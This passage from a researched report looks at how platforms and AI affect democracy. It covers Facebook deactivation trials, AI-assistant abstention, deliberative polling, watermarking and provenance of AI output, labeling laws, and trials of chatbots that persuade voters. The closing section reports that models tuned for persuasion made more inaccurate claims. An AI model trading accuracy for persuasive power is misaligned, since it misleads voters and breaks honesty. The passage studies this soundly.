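In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit Facebook users who are willing to switch off their accounts for money, then randomly choose which of them will do so. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to deactivation. Simply comparing people who use Facebook with people who don't would reveal little about its effects, because those groups also differ in age, politics and much else.

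The biggest American experiments also paid the comparison group to leave, but for a much shorter time. Both groups therefore knew the study was about quitting, so the long-term leavers were less likely to be the only ones giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 54th percentile.

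### Two American elections

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists ran the first large experiment of this kind before the 2018 midterm elections and reported it in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They enrolled almost 2,900 Facebook users, some of whom left the platform for about four weeks. At the end, those who had left knew less about the news and felt slightly better. Their views on political issues had become less polarised, but they disliked the other party about as much as before, and leaving had no clear effect on whether they voted.

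Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team repeated the experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). The researchers offered just over a quarter of the users 150 dollars to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and offered the rest 25 dollars to stay off for one week. They checked turnout against official voting records. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

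Leaving Facebook made people worse at telling real recent events from invented ones. The loss was a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. People who left were also less likely to believe some false stories, such as the claim that the election involved millions of fraudulent ballots, but the overall improvement in spotting falsehoods was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. People who leave seem to hear less news and possibly fewer rumours. Leaving did not make people more confident that the election was legitimate.

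Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on both platforms, which could easily be chance. Even if the change was real, it would undo only about a year and a half of the rise in partisan hostility, at its average rate since 1978. The results rule out an effect on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Leavers took less part in politics, mostly because they wrote fewer political posts and signed fewer online petitions, so they lost some of what Hirschman called "voice".

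Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. If the effect is real, withdrawal is not politically neutral, and parties would have reason to fight over it.

The 2020 experiment did not reproduce the fall in issue polarisation found in 2018. Allcott and colleagues suggest this is because people encounter political argument everywhere during a presidential campaign, or because the two surveys asked about different issues. Either way, the evidence that leaving Facebook reduces partisan conflict is weak.

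The effect on mood was also small. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* that leaving Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. The average psychological intervention improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Researchers who pooled earlier experiments on social media breaks found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*.

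The effects may have been this small partly because few people gave up screens. App records showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved in other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The experiments therefore tested the effect of leaving one company's product rather than of returning to meetings and paper.

People can also give up only part of a service. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers reduced people's exposure to images, audio and video on WhatsApp, which carries many of the country's political rumours. *Deactivation Experiment*, a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants remembered fewer of the false rumours then circulating, but did not become significantly better at judging what was true or significantly less polarised. People who already distrust a politician may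 continue to do so without hearing a particular rumour.

### Leaving Facebook in a divided country

A study in Bosnia and Herzegovina suggests that leaving a platform can do harm. For *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues asked users to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019. The week included the anniversary of the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. The users who left became less friendly towards other ethnic groups, although the researchers had expected a break from divisive posts to make them friendlier.

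People who left had colder feelings towards other groups than people who stayed. They also seemed less willing to cooperate with those groups, although this difference was less certain. Their opinion of the other groups' character hardly changed. They were also much less anxious than people who stayed.

People who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family, which may explain the result. In much of Bosnia, friends and family belong to the same ethnic group, and they talk about the war during that week. Asimovic and colleagues used census data to divide the participants' towns by how ethnically mixed they were. Leaving Facebook lowered people's regard for other groups in the less mixed half of towns and had no effect in the more mixed half.

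People in the less mixed towns may have had few places other than Facebook to meet members of other groups or see their own friends getting along with them. Conciliatory news coverage is an unlikely alternative explanation, because most of the articles the researchers examined on popular Facebook news pages stressed ethnic divisions.

This is a serious problem for withdrawal as a defence of pluralism. If people fall back on those they know, as Allen expects, people in a segregated town will rely on their own group. Their neighbours may be excellent sources on local matters, such as whether a bridge is closed, but poor sources on what the other group wants.

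The evidence has several weaknesses. Only 353 people finished the study. Among people the researchers reached by email, 60 per cent of those told to leave finished, compared with 75 per cent of those told to stay. The researchers thought of the comparison between towns after seeing the main result, and a town's ethnic make-up is only a rough guide to the ethnicity of any one resident's friends. The researchers also could not tell whether people who left had grown colder or people who stayed had grown warmer.

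*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) used the same design as the Bosnian study in Cyprus and found no overall effect on attitudes to other groups. The effect again depended on how mixed people's offline circles were, but only among the 2021 participants. The average harm may therefore be specific to Bosnia or to a week of mourning, while the role of offline circles has some support from both countries.

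The experiments' results are most consistent for knowledge of current events. The table gives effects of leaving Facebook in standard deviations, though the questions differed between studies.

| Experiment | News knowledge | Attitude to the other side | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| US midterms, 2018, four weeks | 0.19 lower | No clear change in dislike of the other party | 0.09 higher |
| US presidential election, 2020, six weeks | 0.10 lower | No clear change in dislike of the other party | 0.06 higher |
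| Bosnia, 2019, one week | 0.27 lower | Regard for other ethnic groups 0.24 lower | 0.18 higher, but uncertain |

Another paid experiment gives its result in its title, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*. Much better evidence on ethnic and political hostility may come from a study by Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025). *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes their plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with data collection scheduled for 2026. They will also examine whether the effects depend on how rich, equal and democratic a country is.

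### Giving up AI assistants

People increasingly ask AI assistants the questions they once put to search engines or colleagues, so withdrawing from online platforms may soon have to include giving up these assistants too. In mid-2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company. A browser extension blocked dozens of assistant websites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

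Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with giving it up for one day. The two-week group also saw more people in person, with no detectable change in their working hours, and was still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the study ended. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. These substitutions don't fully explain the results, because only about 8 per cent of the two-week group's written answers mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives.

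The participants had all agreed to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, an offer that people who depend on it for their jobs would probably refuse. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, contact and work, but not political knowledge or attitudes. More time with other people may help democracy, though the Bosnian study suggests that this depends on who those people are.

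A much smaller study shows how hard leaving can be. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of AI language models in South Korea, most of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards and felt they were imposing when they asked people for help, though some found those people more helpful than the software. They also felt that the work they did alone was more theirs. One student said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could.

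Ten people chosen for their heavy use cannot show how common this is. The Dutch return to paper voting was quick because the polling stations still existed. The experience of these ten people suggests that institutions that want to be able to work without AI also need staff who still know how to do the work.

### What can replace the screen

Leaving a platform frees time, but people may spend it on another app or among people who already agree with them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a more demanding alternative, the deliberative poll, in which researchers survey a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss balanced information, and survey them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the question.

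The best-known American example is *America in One Room*. In September 2019, Fishkin, his Stanford colleague Larry Diamond and their partners brought just over 500 registered voters from around the country to a resort near Dallas for a long weekend. In small groups with trained moderators, the voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Each group also agreed on questions for experts from both sides and for presidential candidates. A comparison group that did not attend answered the same surveys.

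Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some costly proposals from their own side. Supporters of each party also rated the other party's supporters more than ten points higher on a 100-point scale of warmth, a far larger change in partisan feeling than any in the deactivation experiments.

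In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and colleagues found that participants' voting intentions and behaviour still differed from the comparison group's more than a year after the deliberation. They attribute this to a lasting increase in civic engagement. This finding partly answers Farrell and Han, who doubt that a panel meeting for a weekend can form a real public. But it does not show that the warmth between the parties' supporters lasted through the 2020 campaign.

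The weekend also combined many things that could have changed people's minds, including briefing papers, moderators, experts and shared meals. Meeting face to face may not be essential, since a 2021 sequel on climate and energy, held online with automated moderation, also reduced partisan differences. A random sample can inform everyone else, but very few people take part themselves. At one event of 500 people a week, it would take more than 6,000 years to include every registered voter in the United States.

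### One person leaving and everyone leaving

In all the deactivation experiments, the people who left still lived in a society that used the platform. They heard about Facebook posts from friends, followed journalists who read them and voted for candidates who campaigned there. The experiments therefore can't detect effects that a platform has on everyone, including people who don't use it. If Facebook had made the entire 2020 campaign nastier, for example, both those who left and those who stayed would have experienced it, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing many users at once could change how people get information and what the media cover.

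Mass withdrawal could therefore have larger or smaller effects than the experiments suggest. Newspapers might win back readers, so people would lose less knowledge of the news. Small opposition groups might lose their only cheap way to organise, which would be a much greater loss than one person signing fewer petitions. The experiments also lasted only a few weeks, which is too short for new clubs, newspapers or habits to develop.

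Whether people want to leave a platform depends on what others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted an average of 59 dollars to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid 28 dollars for everyone to leave, themselves included. Many were apparently using TikTok because everyone else was. Such users may want a rule that makes everyone leave together.

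Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law makes children withdraw by regulating companies, so it is also a form of containment. It is meant to protect children, who are too young to vote, but it is a large test of whether a democracy can make people leave platforms.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents from before Australia's social media ban until three months after it began. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent of the adolescents reported using a fake account, and others borrowed an account from friends or family. About two-thirds had come across an age check, but the most common kinds only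 required users to state their age or submit a photo. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among those aged 12 and 13.

Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a later survey with similar results. Of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 questioned in July 2026, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and teenagers may not answer frankly about breaking a rule. Still, both studies suggest that the ban has not yet produced the withdrawal whose effects researchers want to measure. In the 2020 American experiment, by contrast, only 15 to 20 per cent of the people paid to leave used the platform on a typical day.

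The government has defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). It has also accused the platforms of complying slowly in order to deter other countries from adopting similar laws (CNA, *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are among the countries that have moved towards such laws.

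The comparison with alcohol is fair in one respect, since a drinking age can be worth having even if many teenagers evade it. But a bartender can see that a grey-haired customer is old enough, whereas an online check that children could not evade would require adults to prove their age too. Unless that proof revealed nothing else about them, adults would lose some of the anonymity that protects private association.

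## Tests of marking: watermarks, provenance records and labels

Most people will stay online, so they need a way to tell what AI has made. Developers can hide a watermark in their models' output. Makers of cameras and editing software can attach a provenance record, which is signed data about a file's origin and later changes. Platforms can put a visible label on a post, but only reliably if their software first finds a watermark or a record. Marking can therefore fail if a detector fails to find the mark, a platform ignores it, or the label makes no difference to the reader.

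### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these picks:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
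2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of all the others. The lists change at every step.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little before the model picks.
4. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists for a piece of text and counts the green tokens.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because a sentence can usually continue in several equally good ways. In the main test, the software multiplied the odds of each green token by about seven. Where green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, the model then picks a green one 88 per cent of the time. But after "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a 99 per cent probability, which stays above 92 per cent even if "Obama" is on the red list. This keeps names and facts intact but leaves only a faint watermark in predictable text.

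A human writer who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens about half the time if each list holds half the vocabulary. In 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, that makes 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector counts 140. Its score is

z = (140 − 100)/√50 ≈ 5.7

About one in a hundred million human-written texts would reach that score by chance. The general formula for the score is z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)), where G is the number of green tokens, T is the text's length in tokens and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary.

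Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if it scores above 4, a threshold that wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. A watermarked text's score grows with the square root of its length, so short texts are hard to judge even when the model strongly favours green tokens.

| Length in tokens | Score if 60 per cent are green | Score if 70 per cent are green |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
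| 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 800 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

A news article is therefore much easier to check than a short post, and a text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach a score of 4. Even with the very low error rate at this threshold, a platform that checked ten million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) notes that most detection methods still adopt or resemble the basic design. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) uses the same score for AI agents that work with images and text.

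### How well detectors find the mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens with a small open model. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable, often because the model was repeating memorised human text. The detector caught every passage in the three-quarters with the most freedom of word choice. These were ideal conditions, since nobody had edited the text.

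Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first text watermark in a large commercial service, as far as its developers know. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each token by tournament. The software draws candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and pairs them. A secret function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again and scored with a new function each round until one token is left. Eight candidates need three rounds, and most of the experiments used the equivalent of 30. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high scores.

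When each match has two candidates, each token keeps the probability the model originally gave it, on average over the random seeds. The green-list method has no such guarantee, because it shifts probability towards the green tokens. To test whether users noticed the tournament, Google compared about 20 million live Gemini responses with and without the watermark. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per cent and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 per cent, both well within chance. In a separate speed test, the tournament slowed a smaller model by about half a per cent.

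The 20 million responses are evidence that the watermark does not harm quality, but they don't measure how often a detector finds it. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on much smaller public models from Google and Mistral, which answered questions written by internet users. SynthID-Text beat the best earlier methods at the same text length, but the comparison let detectors wrongly flag 1 per cent of human texts. That is more than 300 times the error rate in the earlier test. At that setting, a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly accuse about 100 students. A detector can avoid many such mistakes by giving no result for uncertain cases.

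Better models may be harder to watermark because, as Dathathri and colleagues observe, the next-token choices of larger or more advanced models tend to vary less, which leaves less room for a watermark. However, SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages, whereas detectors that rely on writing style do badly on unfamiliar languages and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model produced or processed a text. The absence of one shows very little, because watermarks can be lost or removed and some models never add them.

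### Records of where a file came from

Provenance records can authenticate genuine material as well as identify synthetic material. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials.

A camera that supports the standard writes a list of statements about each picture, such as when and where it was taken. It also computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry for each change, including any use of AI. A reader's software can then check the signatures with the matching public keys, recompute the hash and look up the signer on a list of trusted signers.

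If everything matches, the reader knows who or what signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. C2PA states that this does not make the picture true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged event, and a newspaper can sign a misleading caption. The record can also have gaps, for instance if someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard.

Provenance records are potentially most useful against the liar's dividend. C2PA gives the example of a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest. A signed record makes it harder for the police to dismiss the footage as fake. A human rights organisation can remove details that identify the person who filmed it without making the record useless, and the core standard does not require anyone's name.

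A provenance record would have done less for Michal Šimečka, the Slovak candidate in the faked recording. He could have signed his genuine speeches, but that would not have shown that the recorded conversation was fake. Nor would the recording's lack of a signature, because people who secretly record politicians rarely use equipment that signs its files. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust unsigned media is "Maybe", and it wants to avoid a two-tier system in which such media are always trusted less. Readers may still create one if large publishers sign everything and small ones don't.

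The list of trusted signers is also a source of power, because someone has to decide whether a local newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign camera maker belongs on it. Anyone can use the standard for free, but an organisation that no major platform recognises gains little from signing. Jain and colleagues identified a related bottleneck in 2023: provenance records depend on adoption by large news and social media platforms.

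### Who can read the marks

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector, which checks images, video and audio, to the public. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify material made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Google says more than 180 billion items already carry the SynthID watermark (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). The detector fills part of the gap that the Brennan Center found when chatbots failed to recognise images they had made.

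*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the tool covers the marks of only four companies, so a clean result does not show that a person made the file. Google also bars bulk queries. This makes sense if the aim is to stop people from studying the detector, but it also limits researchers who want to measure how much AI content circulates during an election.

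Text detection is less open. According to Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, Anthropic began watermarking the text of new Claude models on 2 August 2026, wherever it offers them. It had not published any detection tools at the time. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the European Union and let business customers who build on its models choose whether to do so. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes the technology as early, with "significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access to detection first.

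The companies have good reasons for caution. Claude's watermark may fail on short or factual passages (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*). It can also appear on human writing that someone has asked Claude to edit (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). If an immigrant has Claude correct the grammar in a letter to a legislator, a detector could therefore classify the letter as machine-written. If the legislator's office filtered out such letters to block invented constituents, it would also reject this letter from a real constituent.

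A private detector also fails the standard the German Constitutional Court set for elections, because citizens cannot check the result without relying on the company that holds the key. This may be acceptable for a disputed newspaper column. But if a court or an election authority relied on one, the company would in effect be an expert witness whom nobody could cross-examine, sometimes in disputes about its own products.

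### What labels do to belief

Even a perfect detector is useful only if knowing that AI wrote something affects what people think, and for arguments it may not. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people, how accurate people judged them to be, or how willing people were to share them.

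This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more credible. But this experiment gives legislatures little reason to expect that labels will protect voters from AI persuasion.

Labels matter more when readers have to trust the source to assess a claim. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, although the effect was a third as large as that of labelling it false. The label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether AI or people had written them. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to readers assuming that AI had written the whole article with no human involved. A label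 that explains what AI did might therefore cause less unwarranted doubt than one that says "AI-generated".

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images to compare differently worded labels. Some labels described how the image was made, while others warned that it could mislead. All of them reduced belief in the claims accompanying the images, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI did little to change whether people said they would engage with the posts. A voter may share a picture she knows is synthetic because it is funny or expresses what she feels about a candidate.

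A video can still influence people who know it is fake. In experiments that Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had seen a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. A label on the Šimečka recording might therefore have failed to prevent some of the damage, even among voters who believed the label.

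The opposite risk is that people stop believing real footage. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people recognise manipulated political videos but did make them doubt genuine ones. In a 2023 experiment by Kevin Feng and colleagues with 595 people in the United States and Britain, provenance information often helped participants doubt deceptive media, but when it was incomplete or invalid it led some of them to disbelieve honest media too. Ordinary editing can leave gaps in a provenance record, so a platform that displayed every gap as a warning would lead people to distrust a lot of real news.

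How much politicians benefit from such doubt depends on the medium. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had read about it, but mostly failed to do so among people who had seen it on video. The data come from 2020 to 2022, before convincing synthetic video was cheap, so video may offer less protection now.

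Incomplete labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when they put warnings on only some false headlines, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. They called this the implied truth effect. They tested fact-check warnings, but readers could easily make a similar inference that content without an AI label is authentic, especially on a platform that advertises its labelling but catches only some of the fakes.

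The size of these effects in daily life is uncertain. Participants in an online survey look at what researchers show them, while people scrolling through a feed may never notice a small label. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of how many votes it might change.

### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open. Several of the other companies had publicly supported the standard.

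A larger audit by Indicator, a publication about online deception, produced a similar result the same year. Its reporters posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own AI tools. In those cases the same company ran both the generator and the platform, so a lack of cooperation between companies can't explain the failure.

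Both audits took place before the main European and Californian duties applied, so they measure what platforms did voluntarily. Platforms have little commercial reason to do more, because a prominent label may make a popular video less engaging and labelling too much risks complaints. In 2024 Meta began to put "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata indicated AI use, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which was fairer to photographers but less informative for other viewers, and later made the label less prominent on edited images.

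### Marking laws

Governments have started to require marking that platforms did not do on their own. The European Union, China and California all want developers to put hidden marks in AI output, but they differ on what must be visible to people.

| | Starting date | Hidden marks | Visible labels | Duties of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes and some text on public matters | None under the marking article |
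| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Data inside generated files | Content that could confuse the public | Check for marks and label posts |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Developers must offer users the option | From 2027, show provenance data and keep it intact |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark output in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible, except for tools that only help with standard editing. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, gave developers of generators already on the market a few more months to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must also disclose it, though for satire and art the notice can be discreet. Publishers of AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed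 it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The exception for reviewed text makes sense for newspapers, whose readers mainly need to know who is responsible for an article. Depending on how strictly regulators interpret "review", it may also cover a campaign whose staff skim a thousand AI-written posts before publishing them.

The law has changed practice beyond Europe in at least one case, since Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide after signing the EU's voluntary code on marking. OpenAI's decision to start with the EU shows that companies can also limit the effect to one region. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests found editing can weaken the mark, so the meaning of "technically feasible" is likely to stay disputed.

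China's measures go furthest in assigning duties to platforms. A platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no mark but the user declares the content synthetic, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds only traces of AI. These three labels reflect the evidence more accurately than a single label would, and they reduce the temptation to treat unmarked content as genuine.

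The hidden marks must identify the company that provided the AI service and can include a reference number for the content. A developer may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one, but must keep a record of the request for at least six months. In a country where online services must verify users' identities, these records could help officials trace a satirical video to the person who made it.

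California's law requires developers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in their output and provide a free tool for detecting that output. An amendment passed in 2025 postponed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from January 2027. Makers of cameras and phones must offer provenance records from 2028. The law does not cover text, where watermarking is weakest, so it does nothing about invented letters to legislators.

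American law makes it easier to require marks than to restrict election speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two other California laws, one that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and one that banned distributing it. Requiring a hidden mark gives officials less power over political speech because they do not have to decide what is deceptive.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

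The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested how much campaigns disclose their use of AI under differing state rules. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026).

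Many of those videos may have been legal. Some campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, as Ken Paxton's campaign did of James Talarico. State laws on political deepfakes mostly cover misleading depictions of candidates, and no general federal rule requires labels on AI-made campaign advertisements. An AI-generated sunrise behind a slogan probably doesn't need a label. The 70 per cent figure therefore indicates how rarely campaigns disclose their use of AI but doesn't measure how often they deceive.

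The count could also be too low. Researchers can identify disclosed AI videos by their labels, but they have to recognise undisclosed ones themselves, so the more convincing an undisclosed video is, the more likely they are to miss it. Hidden marks would help if researchers had access to detectors and could check thousands of advertisements at once.

Campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a 2024 experiment by Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University, viewers thought less of a candidate whose advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, even when the use of AI was harmless. In attack advertisements, the disclaimer hurt the attacker more than the target. Voluntary disclosure will probably remain rare, because a campaign that discloses can expect to be at a disadvantage against rivals that don't.

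A mandatory rule would remove that disadvantage, but it would affect the parties unequally. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the AI-made advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Most of the labels in 2026 would therefore have appeared on Republican advertisements, which gives Republicans a reason to oppose a rule and Democrats a reason to want one. The parties might agree more easily well before the next campaign, while neither can be sure which will use AI more.

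## Experiments with AI in political conversation: persuasion, correction and mediation

Labeling arguments as AI-written did little to weaken them in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, so it matters how strong those arguments are and who uses them. To test how well AI models can change minds, researchers had about 100,000 people talk with them between 2024 and 2026. In some trials the model campaigned for a candidate or a policy. In others it argued against a conspiracy theory or helped a divided group agree on a statement. A model's ability to change minds through dialogue can therefore threaten a democracy or help defend it, depending on its instructions.

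### Two large persuasion trials

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large trial. The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots that promoted candidates before national elections in the United States (2,306 participants), Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). The American participants named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. They rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

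In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that chatbots that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift is about four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who talked with the chatbot for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who talked with the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points, perhaps because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years before.

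*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the trial published in *Science*, tested what makes a model persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which critics of online campaigning often fear most, added less than half a point.

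Instructions and additional training mattered more. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one this model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Restricting access to frontier models would therefore not stop small groups from building highly persuasive chatbots.

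As the models became more persuasive, they became less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But when they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Almost 30 per cent of the claims made with that combination were inaccurate.

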